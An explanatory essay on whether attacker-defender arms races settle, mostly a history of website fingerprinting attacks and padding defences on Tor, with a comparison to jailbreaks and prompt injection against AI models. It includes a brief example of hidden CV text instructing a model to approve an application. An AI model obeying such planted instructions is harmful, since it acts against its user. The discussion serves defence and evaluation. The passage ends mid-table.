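# Do arms races between learned attackers and learned defenders ever settle for the defender?

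## What the two sides are fighting over, and what it would mean to settle

Website fingerprinting identifies which website a person visits without breaking the encryption on the connection. An eavesdropper records the number, timing and direction of packets, and compares the pattern with patterns she has collected from known sites. Researchers have studied the attack since the late 1990s, in recent years mostly against the anonymity network Tor. Researchers, often the same ones, have also built defences that disguise the pattern but add some data and delay. Attackers adopted machine learning first, and defenders followed later. Few contests between learned attackers and defenders have run as long or produced as many measurements.

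A newer contest is over AI models such as chatbots. Some people look for inputs that make a model do what its developer meant it to refuse, or that turn it against its user. Developers respond with filters, further training and limits on what the model may do. The question for both contests is whether they ever settle for the defender, meaning that attackers' success stops rising at a level the defender can accept. Most of the vocabulary for answering this question comes from fingerprinting.

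### What Tor hides and what it leaves visible

Tor is a network of volunteer-run relays. A user's software picks three of them (a guard, a middle relay and an exit) and builds a path through them, called a circuit. The software wraps the traffic in layers of encryption, and each relay removes one layer. As a result, the guard has the user's network address and the exit has her destination, but no single relay has both.

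Tor sends data in cells of equal size. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson (2004) set the cell at 512 bytes in *Tor*, the paper that introduced the network. Tor Project's *Preliminaries*, part of the technical specification, gives 514 bytes for newer versions of the protocol, of which at most 509 can be content. Tor Project's *Cells (messages on channels)* requires senders to fill any unused space in a fixed-length cell with zeros.

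Making all cells the same size hides the size of each individual message, but not the number of cells, their order or their timing. A page with forty pictures needs more cells than a page of plain text, and the page's code largely determines the order in which the browser fetches its parts. Encryption doesn't help, because it changes a cell's contents but not when the cell passes.

Tor's designers knew this. Earlier plans for onion routing, the scheme on which Tor builds, had called for padding, dummy traffic that hides the real pattern. Dingledine and colleagues left it out because they judged the overhead impractical, and they noted that even a fully padded link was still open to attack. They also listed website fingerprinting among the threats. They guessed, too hopefully as it turned out, that it might work less well against Tor than it had against SafeWeb, an earlier anonymising web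 service, because several streams share one Tor circuit and cells blur the sizes of files.

### The attack as a classification task

Researchers write down one page visit as a trace. In the notation of Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, a trace of N packets is a list of pairs,

w = [(t₁, d₁), (t₂, d₂), …, (t_N, d_N)]

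where t is the time of a packet and d its direction: +1 for a packet that leaves the user's computer, −1 for one that arrives. Here is an invented trace of six packets, with times in seconds:

w = [(0.00, +1), (0.21, −1), (0.22, −1), (0.25, +1), (0.47, −1), (0.48, −1)]

The browser asks for a page, two packets come back, the browser asks for something the page refers to, and two more arrive. Nothing in the list says what any packet contained. Traces of real pages run to thousands of entries, and in that many entries there is plenty of room for one site to differ from another. (On the wire, an eavesdropper sees network packets that may each carry more than one cell. Papers often use "packet" for both.)

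The user's internet provider and the guard relay are both well placed to record such a list, according to *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026). Both can already identify the user and lack only the destination. The guard is better placed because it can read the identifiers of separate circuits and so separate two pages that load at the same time, while the provider sees them mixed together. A client also keeps the same guard for months. The usual assumption is that the attacker is local and passive, meaning she watches one user's connection and does not delay, drop or alter anything on it.

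*Tik-Tok* (2019), a paper on the use of packet timing, describes the standard attack. The attacker chooses which sites to look for, called the monitored sites. She visits each one many times over Tor and labels the trace of every visit with the site's name. She then trains a classifier on these labelled traces, which is a program that takes a trace and returns the name of a site. Finally, she records her victim's traffic and runs the classifier on it. She doesn't need to break any encryption or have special access beyond the ability to record that traffic, and she can do all the training in advance on her own connection.

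How well this works depends heavily on which sites the victim might visit. In a closed world, users visit only the monitored sites, so the classifier has to pick the right site from a known list. Researchers in this setting report accuracy, the share of traces that the classifier names correctly. *TSA-WF* (2025) calls the closed world the best case for the attacker. In an open world, users may visit any site, and the classifier must also recognise traces that come from none of the monitored sites. Nobody can collect traces of the whole web, so experimenters approximate it with a sample that contains many more unmonitored sites than monitored ones.

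Plain accuracy is a poor measure in the open world, because a classifier that labeled every visit "unmonitored" would be very accurate if few visits were to monitored sites. Researchers instead use recall, the share of monitored visits that the attacker detects, and precision, the share of visits she flags as monitored that actually are. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all visits that go to monitored sites. When the base rate is low, even a modest rate of false alarms can make an attack useless in practice.

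### Defences and their overhead

A traffic defence turns an original trace w into a defended trace w′. It can add dummy packets, which the far end discards, and it can hold real packets back. It cannot remove real packets or reverse their direction, because the page still has to load. What this costs the user is the overhead, and Cui and colleagues give it as two ratios:

bandwidth overhead = (|w′| − |w|) / |w|

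delay overhead = (t′ − t) / t

The bars stand for the volume of traffic, t is the visit's completion time without the defence, and t′ is its completion time with the defence.

In *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*, Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) sort most common defences into two categories. Padding-only defences add dummy packets and never delay real ones. Suppose such a defence adds three dummies to the example above, at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40 seconds. The number of packets rises from six to nine, a bandwidth overhead of 50%. The last real packet still arrives at 0.48 seconds, so the delay overhead is zero. Every real packet keeps its original time, and a classifier that has seen enough padded examples may learn to ignore the dummies.

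Blocking defences also delay real packets. The strictest kind is the constant-rate defence, which sends packets on the same fixed schedule for every page. In the same example, suppose the schedule is one packet each way every tenth of a second, with a dummy in every slot that has no real packet. The first two replies now arrive at 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. If the browser needs both before it can make its second request, that request leaves at 0.5 seconds, and the last two replies arrive at 0.8 and 0.9. The visit now uses twenty packets instead of six, an overhead of 233%, and takes 88% longer. The eavesdropper sees a perfectly regular stream and can learn only from when it stops.

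That regularity protects the traffic because no classifier can tell two sites apart if they produce the same defended trace, however much data or computing power it has. If the traces of different sites overlap only partly, the overlap still limits how accurate any attacker can be. Researchers call this maximum accuracy the Bayes limit. Random dummy packets also create some overlap, but they leave much of the original pattern in place.

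A defence's overhead depends on the link and the websites, so a figure measured in one setting can be wrong by a factor of ten or more in another. In theory a padding-only defence adds no delay, but on a real link the dummy packets compete with real ones for capacity. Pulls and colleagues simulated a padding-only defence called Break-Pad, which added 75% more data and no delay when the link had unlimited capacity. When they capped the link at the highest packet rate in each undefended trace, the delay overhead was 333%. On a second collection of traces, with the same kind of cap, it was only 19%. They warn that their simulator may overstate delay.

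### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer meant it to refuse, such as helping with a weapon. The user is the attacker and the developer is the defender. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as "misuse enablement", in which the attacker wants the output and the harm falls on other people later. A universal jailbreak works across most requests of a forbidden kind, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works only once.

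In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's interests. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden text in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The danger grows with what the system can do. An injected assistant with access to a mailbox can leak emails or send new ones. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. NIST's terminology gives some support to that usage, because it includes a category of "direct" prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user.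 From here on, the term covers only the third-party kind.

Prompt injection resembles an older software flaw called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ended up running as a database command. Programmers fixed SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. For that reason, David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He advises designers to make attacks less likely and less damaging.

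Attacks on AI systems resemble fingerprinting in that a learned system faces an opponent who can search for ways to defeat it. The designer of a traffic defence can try thousands of padding schemes on a copy of the attacker's classifier, and the attacker can then retrain the classifier on the padded traffic. Similarly, a jailbreaker can try thousands of phrasings on a model. But in fingerprinting the attacker uses the classifier to identify traffic that the defender has disguised, whereas in AI systems the defender often uses one to screen a model's inputs and outputs, which the attacker tries to disguise.

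The two cases also differ in how time and repetition affect each side. An eavesdropper can store a trace today and run a better classifier on it next year, so a traffic defence has to withstand attacks that do not exist yet. A company can replace a weak filter overnight, but a jailbreaker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 63%, so an attack success rate means very little without the number of attempts.

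### Attackers who know the defence

Any defence looks good against an attacker who doesn't know about it. A classifier trained only on undefended traces will do badly on padded ones, and a list of old jailbreaks will mostly fail on a model whose developer trained it on that list. Tests like these, in which the attacks ignore the defence, are called static tests. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and trains or searches against it specifically. In fingerprinting, she installs the defence, visits the monitored sites through it and trains on the defended traces. Against an AI system, she adjusts her search to whatever the filter or the extra training seems to block.

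The reason for assuming such a capable opponent goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. His principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design, as long as a key stays secret. Designs leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a design. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to AI models. It gives the attacker knowledge of the defence and a large computing budget, so that the results reflect the strength of the defence rather than the tester's limited resources.

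A traffic defence can use randomness the way a cipher uses a secret key. Pulls and colleagues generate a fresh defence for every connection, so the attacker cannot train on the exact one she will face. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, though, we assume she can get the generator and train on as many of its defences as she likes. A random defence therefore works only to the extent that it still confuses her after that training.

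### What counts as settling

Three tests decide whether a contest has settled for the defender, and a defence has to pass all of them.

For the arms race to settle in the defender's favour, the defence must first be durable, meaning that attackers' success rate stops rising even as new adaptive attackers arrive with better models, more data and more computing power. A good result against last year's best attack does not show that a defence is durable.

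The level of protection is the success rate at which attackers stop improving. In a closed world of a hundred equally likely sites, blind guessing is right 1% of the time. An attacker who levels off at 5% has learned little about any single visit, but one who levels off at 60% has learned a great deal, even if that rate is stable. For an AI system, the level is the attack success rate at a stated number of attempts, and how high a rate is tolerable depends on the harm one success can do.

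Defences add overhead that users must be willing to accept. In traffic defences, the overhead is extra data and delay. In AI systems, it is extra computing, refusals of harmless requests and poorer answers. One method that NIST describes sends several randomly altered copies of each prompt through the model and combines the results, so every question takes several queries and the answer may be worse. For Tor, overhead can also weaken the protection itself. Dingledine and colleagues pointed out that an anonymity system hides its users among one another, so a slow system that drives people away leaves the rest more exposed. They also reported that volunteers preferred not to run constant-rate padding.

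A contest can settle by proof, meaning an argument that covers every attacker the assumptions allow, including those nobody has built yet. Cryptographers aim for this when they define security against all attackers with a given amount of computing power. The constant-rate stream comes close by simpler means, since identical traces carry no information to extract. Proofs for learned systems are much rarer. NIST notes that many machine-learning tasks lack any algorithm with theoretical security, and that formal verification in other fields has been so expensive that people use it mainly where regulators require it.

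A contest can also settle when attacks remain possible but take more money, skill or time than success is worth to the people who might try them. This is a weaker result, and any claim of it should be dated, because computing gets cheaper and a method that took an expert months to find can take someone else minutes to copy. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours has no claim to security comparable to that of a good cipher, which would take more computation to break than present technology can deliver. There is a wide range between those two cases, and whether the money, skill or time required deters an attacker depends on who the attacker is.

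The clearest sign that the contest has not settled is a defence whose measured protection shrinks each time someone trains a stronger attack. A few years without a successful attack are little evidence that it has settled, since nobody may have tried.

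## 1998 to 2014: the first attacks and the first defence with a proof

The first attackers didn't need machine learning, because they could measure the size of every file from the traffic. Under HTTP 1.0, an early version of the web's protocol, a browser opened a separate connection for each picture or script on a page. Encryption hides a file's contents but barely changes its length, so an eavesdropper could add up the bytes on each connection and compare the list of sizes with lists she had made herself. Heyning Cheng and Ron Avnur tried this in 1998 on pages from three websites, and *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* (2014) lists their accuracy as 96% on 489 pages. That figure somewhat overstates the attack's strength. Dyer, Coull and colleagues point out in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (2012) that it assumes exact knowledge of the file sizes, which encrypted traffic does not always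 give.

Hintz (2003) named the attack in *Fingerprinting Websites Using Traffic Analysis*, a 2002 workshop paper published a year later. The paper tested the attack against SafeWeb on five popular pages. Panchenko, Niessen and colleagues, in *Website Fingerprinting in Onion Routing Based Anonymization Networks*, put its accuracy at 45 to 75%, while *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* lists 100%. The discrepancy matters little for a test of only five pages. Also in 2002, Qixiang Sun and colleagues looked for 2,000 pages among 100,000 and recognised about 75% of them. Padding cut the recognition rate to 4% but tripled the volume of data.

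HTTP 1.1 closed this leak by accident. It reuses one connection for many files, as a Tor circuit does, so an eavesdropper can no longer easily tell where one file ends and the next begins. In 2006, Marc Liberatore and Brian Levine instead counted the packets of each length in each direction and gave the counts to a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent. The classifier correctly identified web pages loaded through a single encrypted proxy roughly 70% of the time.

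Tor did much better at first. In 2009, Dominik Herrmann, Rolf Wendolsky and Hannes Federrath refined the packet-length attack by replacing raw counts with relative frequencies, and tested it on 775 websites. According to Panchenko and colleagues, the attack was right more than 90% of the time on every system that used a single proxy, but 20% of the time on JAP, another anonymity network, and just under 3% of the time on Tor. This was roughly the result Tor's designers had hoped for, since Tor's equal-sized cells hide the packet lengths the classifier depended on.

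Two years later Panchenko and colleagues raised the Tor figure to 55%, and some of the gain came from better measurement. Over a third of the pages had not finished loading when the earlier test's 90-second limit ran out. Waiting up to 600 seconds took the old classifier from 3% to 7%. A support vector machine, a stronger classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes of traces, reached 31%. Adding hand-designed features raised that to 47%. These included the total bytes in each direction, the size of the page's HTML document and the amount of data that passes before the traffic changes direction. Removing broken page loads and duplicate sites from the data brought the figure to 55%. In an open-world test with five monitored pages, the attack detected 56 to 73% of visits to those pages and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of other visits.

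Tor's developers responded by randomising the order in which the browser requests the parts of a page, but this did not help. In *Touching from a Distance* (2012), Cai, Zhang and colleagues picked the right page out of 100 at least half the time whatever the defence, and over 90% of the time against some.

### Why light padding fails

Most defences of the period changed packet lengths, and they looked effective in early tests. Padding every packet to 1,500 bytes, usually the largest size a network carries, cut the accuracy of Liberatore and Levine's attack from 68% to about 7% in their own test of 1,000 pages. Dyer and colleagues applied nine such defences to recorded visits and retrained seven classifiers on the defended traffic. The table gives some of their results for a closed world of 128 sites, where blind guessing is right 0.8% of the time. Traffic morphing and direct target sampling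 make one site's packet lengths resemble another's.

| Defence | Extra data | Accuracy of Panchenko's classifier | Accuracy from total bytes alone | Accuracy from time, bytes and bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| One random padding length per session | 7% | 91% | 55% | 92% |
| Every packet padded to 1,500 bytes | 58% | 90% | 63% | 88% |
| Traffic morphing | 50% | 89% | 43% | 86% |
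| Direct target sampling | 67% | 82% | 41% | 80% |

A classifier that saw only the total bytes in each direction was still right 41% of the time against the strongest of the nine defences, because padding packets can leave pages with different totals. Suppose one page takes 200 packets of 1,000 bytes and another takes 300. Padding each packet to 1,500 bytes raises the totals from 200,000 and 300,000 bytes to 300,000 and 450,000, so the second page is still 50% larger than the first.

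Dyer and colleagues also built a classifier from three coarse features: total time, total bytes each way, and the bytes in each burst (an unbroken run of packets in one direction). It used naive Bayes, a much simpler method than Panchenko's support vector machine, and did about as well against the defences. They concluded that the choice of classification method hardly matters compared with the choice of features. This was a problem for defences that add little traffic, because small changes to single packets leave the totals for different pages far apart. Hiding a total requires sending dummy traffic until small pages use as many bytes as big ones.

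### BuFLO and its faults

Dyer and colleagues specified a deliberately wasteful constant-rate defence, BuFLO (Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscator), to find out whether any defence would work. It sends a packet of d bytes every ρ milliseconds in each direction for at least τ milliseconds, using dummy packets when there is no data to send. If a page needs longer than τ, BuFLO keeps to the same schedule until all the page's data has been sent.

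When BuFLO sent 1,500-byte packets every 20 milliseconds for at least ten seconds, the best classifier's accuracy on 128 sites fell to 5%, at a bandwidth overhead of 419%. But a page that took longer than ten seconds to send still revealed its approximate size through its total transfer time. Settings with less overhead made this problem worse. With no minimum time and 1,000-byte packets every 40 milliseconds, the overhead was 94% and accuracy was 27%. A classifier that used only total time improved from 10% to 27% under this setting, because slowing every transfer widened the time differences between pages.

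*Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2014) then presented an attack designed specifically to break defences. It is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a new trace with all the training traces and predicts the site of the closest ones. The distance between two traces is a weighted sum over nearly 4,000 features, and training lowers the weights of features that don't help tell sites apart. If a defence hides packet lengths, their weights shrink and the classifier relies on the remaining features.

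On 100 sites, this attack was right 82% of the time against traffic morphing, 30% against decoy pages and 10% against BuFLO. The decoy defence loads a random second page alongside the real one. Panchenko and colleagues, who proposed it, had reported that it cut the accuracy of their own attack from 55% to 3% on 775 sites. The two tests differ in size, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but BuFLO's 10% was no more reliable than the decoys' 3% as a guide to how well the next attack would do.

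### Tamaraw, step by step

In *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2014), Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues identified two flaws in BuFLO. It sends as many packets upstream as downstream, which wastes data because browsers mostly receive, and it fails to hide the total number of downstream packets on long pages. They called their repaired version Tamaraw.

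Every packet in Tamaraw is 750 bytes long. The two directions run at separate fixed rates: in the main configuration the user's computer sends a packet every 20 milliseconds and receives one every 6. Dummies fill the empty slots, as in BuFLO. When the page has finished loading, both ends go on sending dummies until the number of packets in each direction reaches a multiple of a fixed number L, which Cai and colleagues set at 100. So if I packets have come in by the end of the page, and

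A × L < I ≤ (A + 1) × L

for some whole number A, the defence raises the incoming total to (A + 1) × L. It treats the outgoing packets in the same way.

Suppose one page finishes after 1,230 incoming and 369 outgoing packets, and another after 1,290 and 387. Tamaraw pads both to 1,300 incoming and 400 outgoing. Since it uses the same packet size, incoming rate and outgoing rate for every page, these two final counts determine the whole trace. All pages with the same final counts therefore form a bucket in which the traces are identical and an eavesdropper cannot tell the pages apart. Under BuFLO, two pages that both run past the minimum time look alike only if they finish on exactly the same packet.

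This argument applies to an ideal stream. Cai and colleagues simulated Tamaraw on recorded page loads and assumed that both ends know when a page has finished, though they concede that a proxy can't easily tell. A real connection would also have to keep to the schedule when the network is busy, or the gaps between packets would reveal information again.

### The best that any attacker can do

Suppose ten visits produce exactly the same defended trace, four of them to site A and three each to sites B and C. The attacker cannot tell these visits apart. She is right four times in ten if she always answers A, and three times in ten if she sticks to B or sticks to C. Switching between answers at random gives a result somewhere in between on average, so no classifier can be expected to do better than 40% on this trace.

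Now add a second trace, shared by five visits: four to site D and one to site A. The best answer is D, which is right 80% of the time. Over all fifteen visits, the attacker can be right at most 4 + 4 = 8 times, or 53%. (The plain average of 40% and 80% would be 60%, but visits produce the first trace twice as often as the second, so it counts double.)

For any number of traces, let N be the number of visits and n(s, p) the number of visits to site s that produce the defended trace p. Then

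highest possible accuracy = (1/N) × Σₚ maxₛ n(s, p)

To calculate the Bayes limit, we count, for each trace, how many visits to each site produced it, and keep the largest count. We then add up these largest counts and divide by the total number of visits. Wang and colleagues derive the limit by giving the attacker every advantage, including training on the same visits she later has to classify. If the defence is random, probabilities replace the counts. Her best guess is then the site with the highest product of the probability of a visit and the probability that a visit produces the trace.

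If all sites are equally popular and each always lands in the same bucket, the attacker gets one site right per bucket, so the limit on its accuracy is the number of buckets divided by the number of sites. Cai and colleagues put 800 popular sites through both defences, each with a bandwidth overhead of about 130%. Tamaraw sorted the sites into 18 buckets, which gives a limit of 2.25%, while BuFLO left 553 buckets and a limit of 69%. BuFLO's protection evidently depends heavily on the sites, since the nearest-neighbour attack had reached only 10% accuracy on a collection where most pages loaded within BuFLO's ten-second minimum.

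As long as the defence, the sites and each site's share of visits stay the same, a better classifier's accuracy can approach the Bayes limit but not exceed it. The race against a fixed defence therefore has to end, and the limit determines who wins. The defender wins if the limit is 2.25%, but if almost every site has its own trace, the limit is close to 100% and the attacker wins. The limit also changes if the attacker learns something from outside the traffic. If she knows that her victim reads site A every morning, A's share of each bucket goes up and her best guess improves.

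Setting a lower limit on an attacker's accuracy requires sending more data, and Cai and colleagues worked out the minimum that any defence must add for a given limit. They considered an attacker who looks only at the total size of a page. The defence that adds the least data sorts the pages by size, divides the list into groups and pads every page to the size of the largest in its group. With four pages of 1, 2, 9 and 10 megabytes, using two groups raises the total from 22 megabytes to 24, an overhead of 9%, and the attacker is right half the time. Reducing her accuracy to 25% requires padding all four pages to 10 megabytes, an overhead of 82%. Tamaraw's overhead was at least about seven times the minimum for its level of protection, but the minimum assumes a defender who knows every page's size in advance.

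### Supersequences, and what the browser would have to know

Wang and colleagues proposed their attack together with a defence meant to use such knowledge. They write a Tor trace as a string, with + for an outgoing cell and − for an incoming one. A supersequence of two strings can be turned into either of them by deleting symbols. For example, a shortest supersequence of + − − + and + − + − is + − − + −. If two pages have those traces, the defence can send the longer pattern for both, with a dummy cell wherever the real page has nothing to send. The two traces then become identical, with one extra cell each. Finding the shortest supersequence of many long strings is computationally intractable in general, so they used an approximation. They used a clustering algorithm to decide which pages should share a pattern.

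They wanted a defence that gave a stronger guarantee than Tamaraw and added less data. Tamaraw limits only the attacker's average accuracy, so the attacker can still do much better on some sites. When they ran their attack against Tamaraw on 100 sites, it was right 9% of the time overall, but above 20% for 16 of the sites and 60% for one. *The One-Page Setting*, a later paper, argues that researchers should judge every defence by how well it protects a single page, and reports that Tamaraw fails this test. The supersequence defence instead caps the attacker's accuracy on every trace. With the cap at 10%, it added 59% more data, which was less than Tamaraw added on the same traces, and the attack was right 6.8% of the time.

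However, the browser must identify the page it is about to load to choose the right pattern, and someone must have already loaded that page and assigned it to a group. The cap holds only for the recorded visits that Wang and colleagues used to build the groups. A page that has changed since it was recorded may no longer fit its pattern. Storing a library of patterns is also a privacy risk, because Tor Browser deliberately keeps nothing on disk.

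Wang and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the information that a page has ended, so it can cover unfamiliar sites. It sends every page in the same pattern and pads each one to the next of several fixed stopping points, much as Tamaraw pads to a multiple of L. Defences that were told which page was loading sent less data than this version only some of the time. The large savings appeared when the defence had a list of every packet in the visit beforehand, which a real browser does not have.

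### Estimating the limit from data

Counting identical traces works only if a defence produces some. If the network delays each packet by a random fraction of a millisecond, every trace is unique, each bucket contains one visit and the formula gives a limit of 100%, even if no real attacker could come close to it. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, avoids this by measuring a nearest-neighbour classifier's error rate and using it to calculate how well the best possible attacker could do.

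With enough data, a visit's nearest neighbour has almost the same trace, so the neighbour's site is like a second random draw from the sites that produce such traces. In the example of the ten visits, the visit and its neighbour are both to site A with probability 0.4 × 0.4, both to B with probability 0.3 × 0.3, and the same for C. They agree 34% of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore wrong 66% of the time, against 60% for the best attacker. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 how far apart the two error rates can be. For k sites, if R is the nearest-neighbour error and R* the best attacker's,

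R* ≥ ((k − 1)/k) × (1 − √(1 − (k/(k − 1)) × R))

With k = 3 and R = 0.66, the right-hand side is 0.60, which is the exact answer. The bound is often looser. With 100 sites and a nearest-neighbour classifier that is right 10% of the time, the formula guarantees only that no attacker will be right more than 31% of the time. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it strictly holds only as the amount of data grows without limit.

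In return, Cherubin's method needs no knowledge of how a defence works, and it can handle defences that use randomness. Its estimates imply that the best attacker in a closed world could reach at most 94% accuracy on ordinary Tor traffic, 57% with decoy pages, 43% with BuFLO and 31% with Tamaraw.

These ceilings apply only to an attacker who uses the same features as the estimate. Cherubin's classifier compared hand-picked summaries of each trace from earlier research, such as packet counts and burst lengths, so the estimate misses any information those summaries leave out. Cherubin noted that the features had not improved much in three years, and took this as a sign that attackers might find it hard to beat the estimates by much. Veicht, Renggli and Barradas (2023) object in *DeepSE-WF* that attacks increasingly rely on deep learning. Such attacks find their own features in the raw trace,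 so a ceiling calculated from hand-picked features may not hold for them.

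## 2015 to 2018: cheap padding, and its defeat by deep learning

Constant-rate defences limited how well any attacker could do, but they made pages very slow. Juarez, Imani and colleagues (2015), in *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense*, measured the extra delay of BuFLO, Tamaraw and a related design at 145 to 200%, which would stretch a five-second page load to between twelve and fifteen seconds. They thought Tor, already slow, could handle extra data more easily than extra delay. Tor's capacity was scarcest at the exit relays, but dummy packets can stop before them, at the guard or middle relay. Tor's developers also favoured padding that leaves real packets alone.

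### WTF-PAD: filling unusual gaps

Juarez and colleagues called their padding-only defence WTF-PAD. They based it on adaptive padding, which Vitaly Shmatikov and Ming-Hsiu Wang devised in 2006 against a different attack on anonymity networks. The pauses between bursts of web traffic help to identify a site. Adaptive padding fills unusually long pauses with fake bursts.

Both ends of the connection run the same procedure. After each real packet, the program draws a random waiting time from a table based on the pauses between bursts in ordinary web traffic. If another real packet arrives before the time runs out, the program sends it at once and draws again. If the time runs out first, the program sends a dummy packet and starts a fake burst, drawing from a second table of the much shorter waits typical within a burst. Both tables include some infinite waits, which let the padding stop. If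 the first table has 300 ordinary entries and 33 infinite ones, the program draws a finite wait about 90% of the time.

Juarez and colleagues tested the defence on 100 home pages, with 40 visits to each. It added 54% more data and no delay. The nearest-neighbour attack from 2014 was right 91% of the time on undefended traffic and 17% of the time on defended traffic. Two support vector machines reached 15% and 23% against the defence, and Dyer's classifier of time, bytes and bursts reached 26%. These results were not much worse than Tamaraw's on the same pages. But Juarez and colleagues had chosen some of the defence's settings because they worked best against the nearest-neighbour attack. They also found that, past a certain point, more padding added data without lowering that attack's accuracy below about 15%.

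### Two attackers with better features

Their tests did not include two strong attacks from the same period, CUMUL and k-fingerprinting. Both still relied on hand-designed features.

*Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale* (Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues, 2016) introduced CUMUL, an attack that keeps a running total of a trace, adding the length of each outgoing packet and subtracting the length of each incoming one. For a trace with directions +, −, −, +, −, − and packets of length 1, the total runs 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2. CUMUL takes 100 points along this curve, adds four overall totals, and gives the 104 numbers to a support vector machine. The curve captures both the order of the packets and the shape of the bursts, but padding distorts it easily, because a single incoming dummy packet lowers every later value by that packet's length.

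*k-fingerprinting* (Hayes and Danezis, 2015) used 150 features and a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a trace, such as whether it has more than a certain number of incoming packets, and assigns it to one of the tree's leaves. The list of leaves from all the trees is the trace's fingerprint, and two traces are similar if they share most of their leaves. In a closed world, the attack instead takes a vote among the trees. The most useful feature was the number of incoming packets, while statistics on the time between packets ranked only 40th to 70th.

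On 100 sites with a simple version of adaptive padding, k-fingerprinting was right 30% of the time, the nearest-neighbour attack 19% and CUMUL 16%. The defence looked almost twice as good against CUMUL as against k-fingerprinting. Hayes and Danezis explained that an attack with a narrow set of features suffers badly when a defence targets those features. Their k-fingerprinting attack also used packet timings and burst patterns, so it had other features to rely on.

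### Walkie-Talkie: making two sites look alike

Wang and Goldberg (2017), in *Walkie-Talkie*, tried to get the guarantee of a constant-rate defence with much lower overhead. They modified the browser to send new requests only after servers have answered all earlier ones. Traffic then alternates between outgoing and incoming bursts, so a short list of burst sizes describes a whole page.

The defence pairs each sensitive page with a non-sensitive one and pads both to the same sequence of bursts, giving each burst the larger of the two sizes. Suppose one page sends 2 cells and receives 10, then sends 1 and receives 30. Its partner sends 1 and receives 14, sends 3 and receives 20, then sends 1 and receives 5. Both pages will send 2 and receive 14, send 3 and receive 30, then send 1 and receive 5. Each page then takes 55 cells instead of 43 or 44, an overhead of 25 to 28%. Loading both pages,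 as the decoy defence does, would take 87 cells.

Like the supersequence defence, Walkie-Talkie needs information about pages in advance, but far less of it. Wang and Goldberg could describe a page's bursts in about 20 bytes, compared with 36 kilobytes for its full sequence of cells, so a list of 100,000 pages would take only 2 megabytes. They measured overheads of 31% in data and 34% in time. The strongest attack they tried, Panchenko's support vector machine from 2011, was right 44% of the time on 100 sites, compared with 41% for k-fingerprinting, 28% for nearest neighbours and 20% for CUMUL. The CUMUL result probably overstates the defence's strength, because their version of CUMUL was right only 64% of the time on undefended traffic, where other researchers got more than 90%.

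They also argued that no attack, present or future, could exceed 50%, because every defended trace could have come from either of two pages. For an attacker looking for one sensitive page, the highest possible precision is

p / (p + (1 − p) × p′)

where p is the probability that the user really visits the page and p′ the probability that she uses it as a decoy while visiting another. If p is 1% and p′ is 5%, an attacker who reports a visit will be right at most 17% of the time.

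Some of this protection disappears if the attacker knows which sites are popular. In Wang and Goldberg's model of real browsing, an attacker who reported only the most likely cases could reach 90% precision while catching a quarter of the visits to sensitive pages. The basic version also leaves the timing of incoming packets unchanged. Wang and Goldberg doubted that anyone could use this timing, partly because the nearest-neighbour attack did no better than chance with timing alone. Hiding the timing would raise the overheads to 50% in data and 66% in time.

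### Attackers that find their own features

Dyer and colleagues concluded in 2012 that the choice of features matters much more than the choice of classifier. With deep learning, the classifier learns the features itself. Rimmer, Preuveneers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Website Fingerprinting through Deep Learning*, gave three kinds of neural network only the direction of each cell, as a string of +1s and −1s. They collected 2,500 visits to each of 900 sites, the largest collection of its kind at the time.

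This did not greatly improve accuracy on undefended traffic. Rimmer and colleagues' best network was 96.7% accurate on 100 sites, while CUMUL reached 97.7% with slightly less data. With only 100 visits per site, the network reached 81% and CUMUL 95%. Rimmer and colleagues did not test any defences, but they expected learned features to matter against them. A defender can study a list of hand-built features and hide them one by one, but a network can learn new features from the defended traffic.

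*Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) tested this on both low-overhead defences. Three of WTF-PAD's five designers, including Juarez, helped write the paper, which broke their defence. The attack is a convolutional network, a type best known for recognising objects in images. It reads the first 5,000 directions of a trace. Each filter in the first layer covers eight consecutive values and responds strongly when they match a pattern it has learned. The filter slides along the whole trace, so it can find the pattern anywhere. The network then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so a few dummies shifting the pattern make little difference. Eight such layers build longer patterns from shorter ones, and two further layers use them to choose a site.

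They trained the network on 1,000 visits to each of 95 sites, which took about an hour on one consumer graphics card. The table gives its accuracy and that of earlier attacks, all of which they retrained on the defended traffic.

| Defence | Extra data | Extra delay | Nearest neighbour | CUMUL | k-fingerprinting | Rimmer's network | Deep Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
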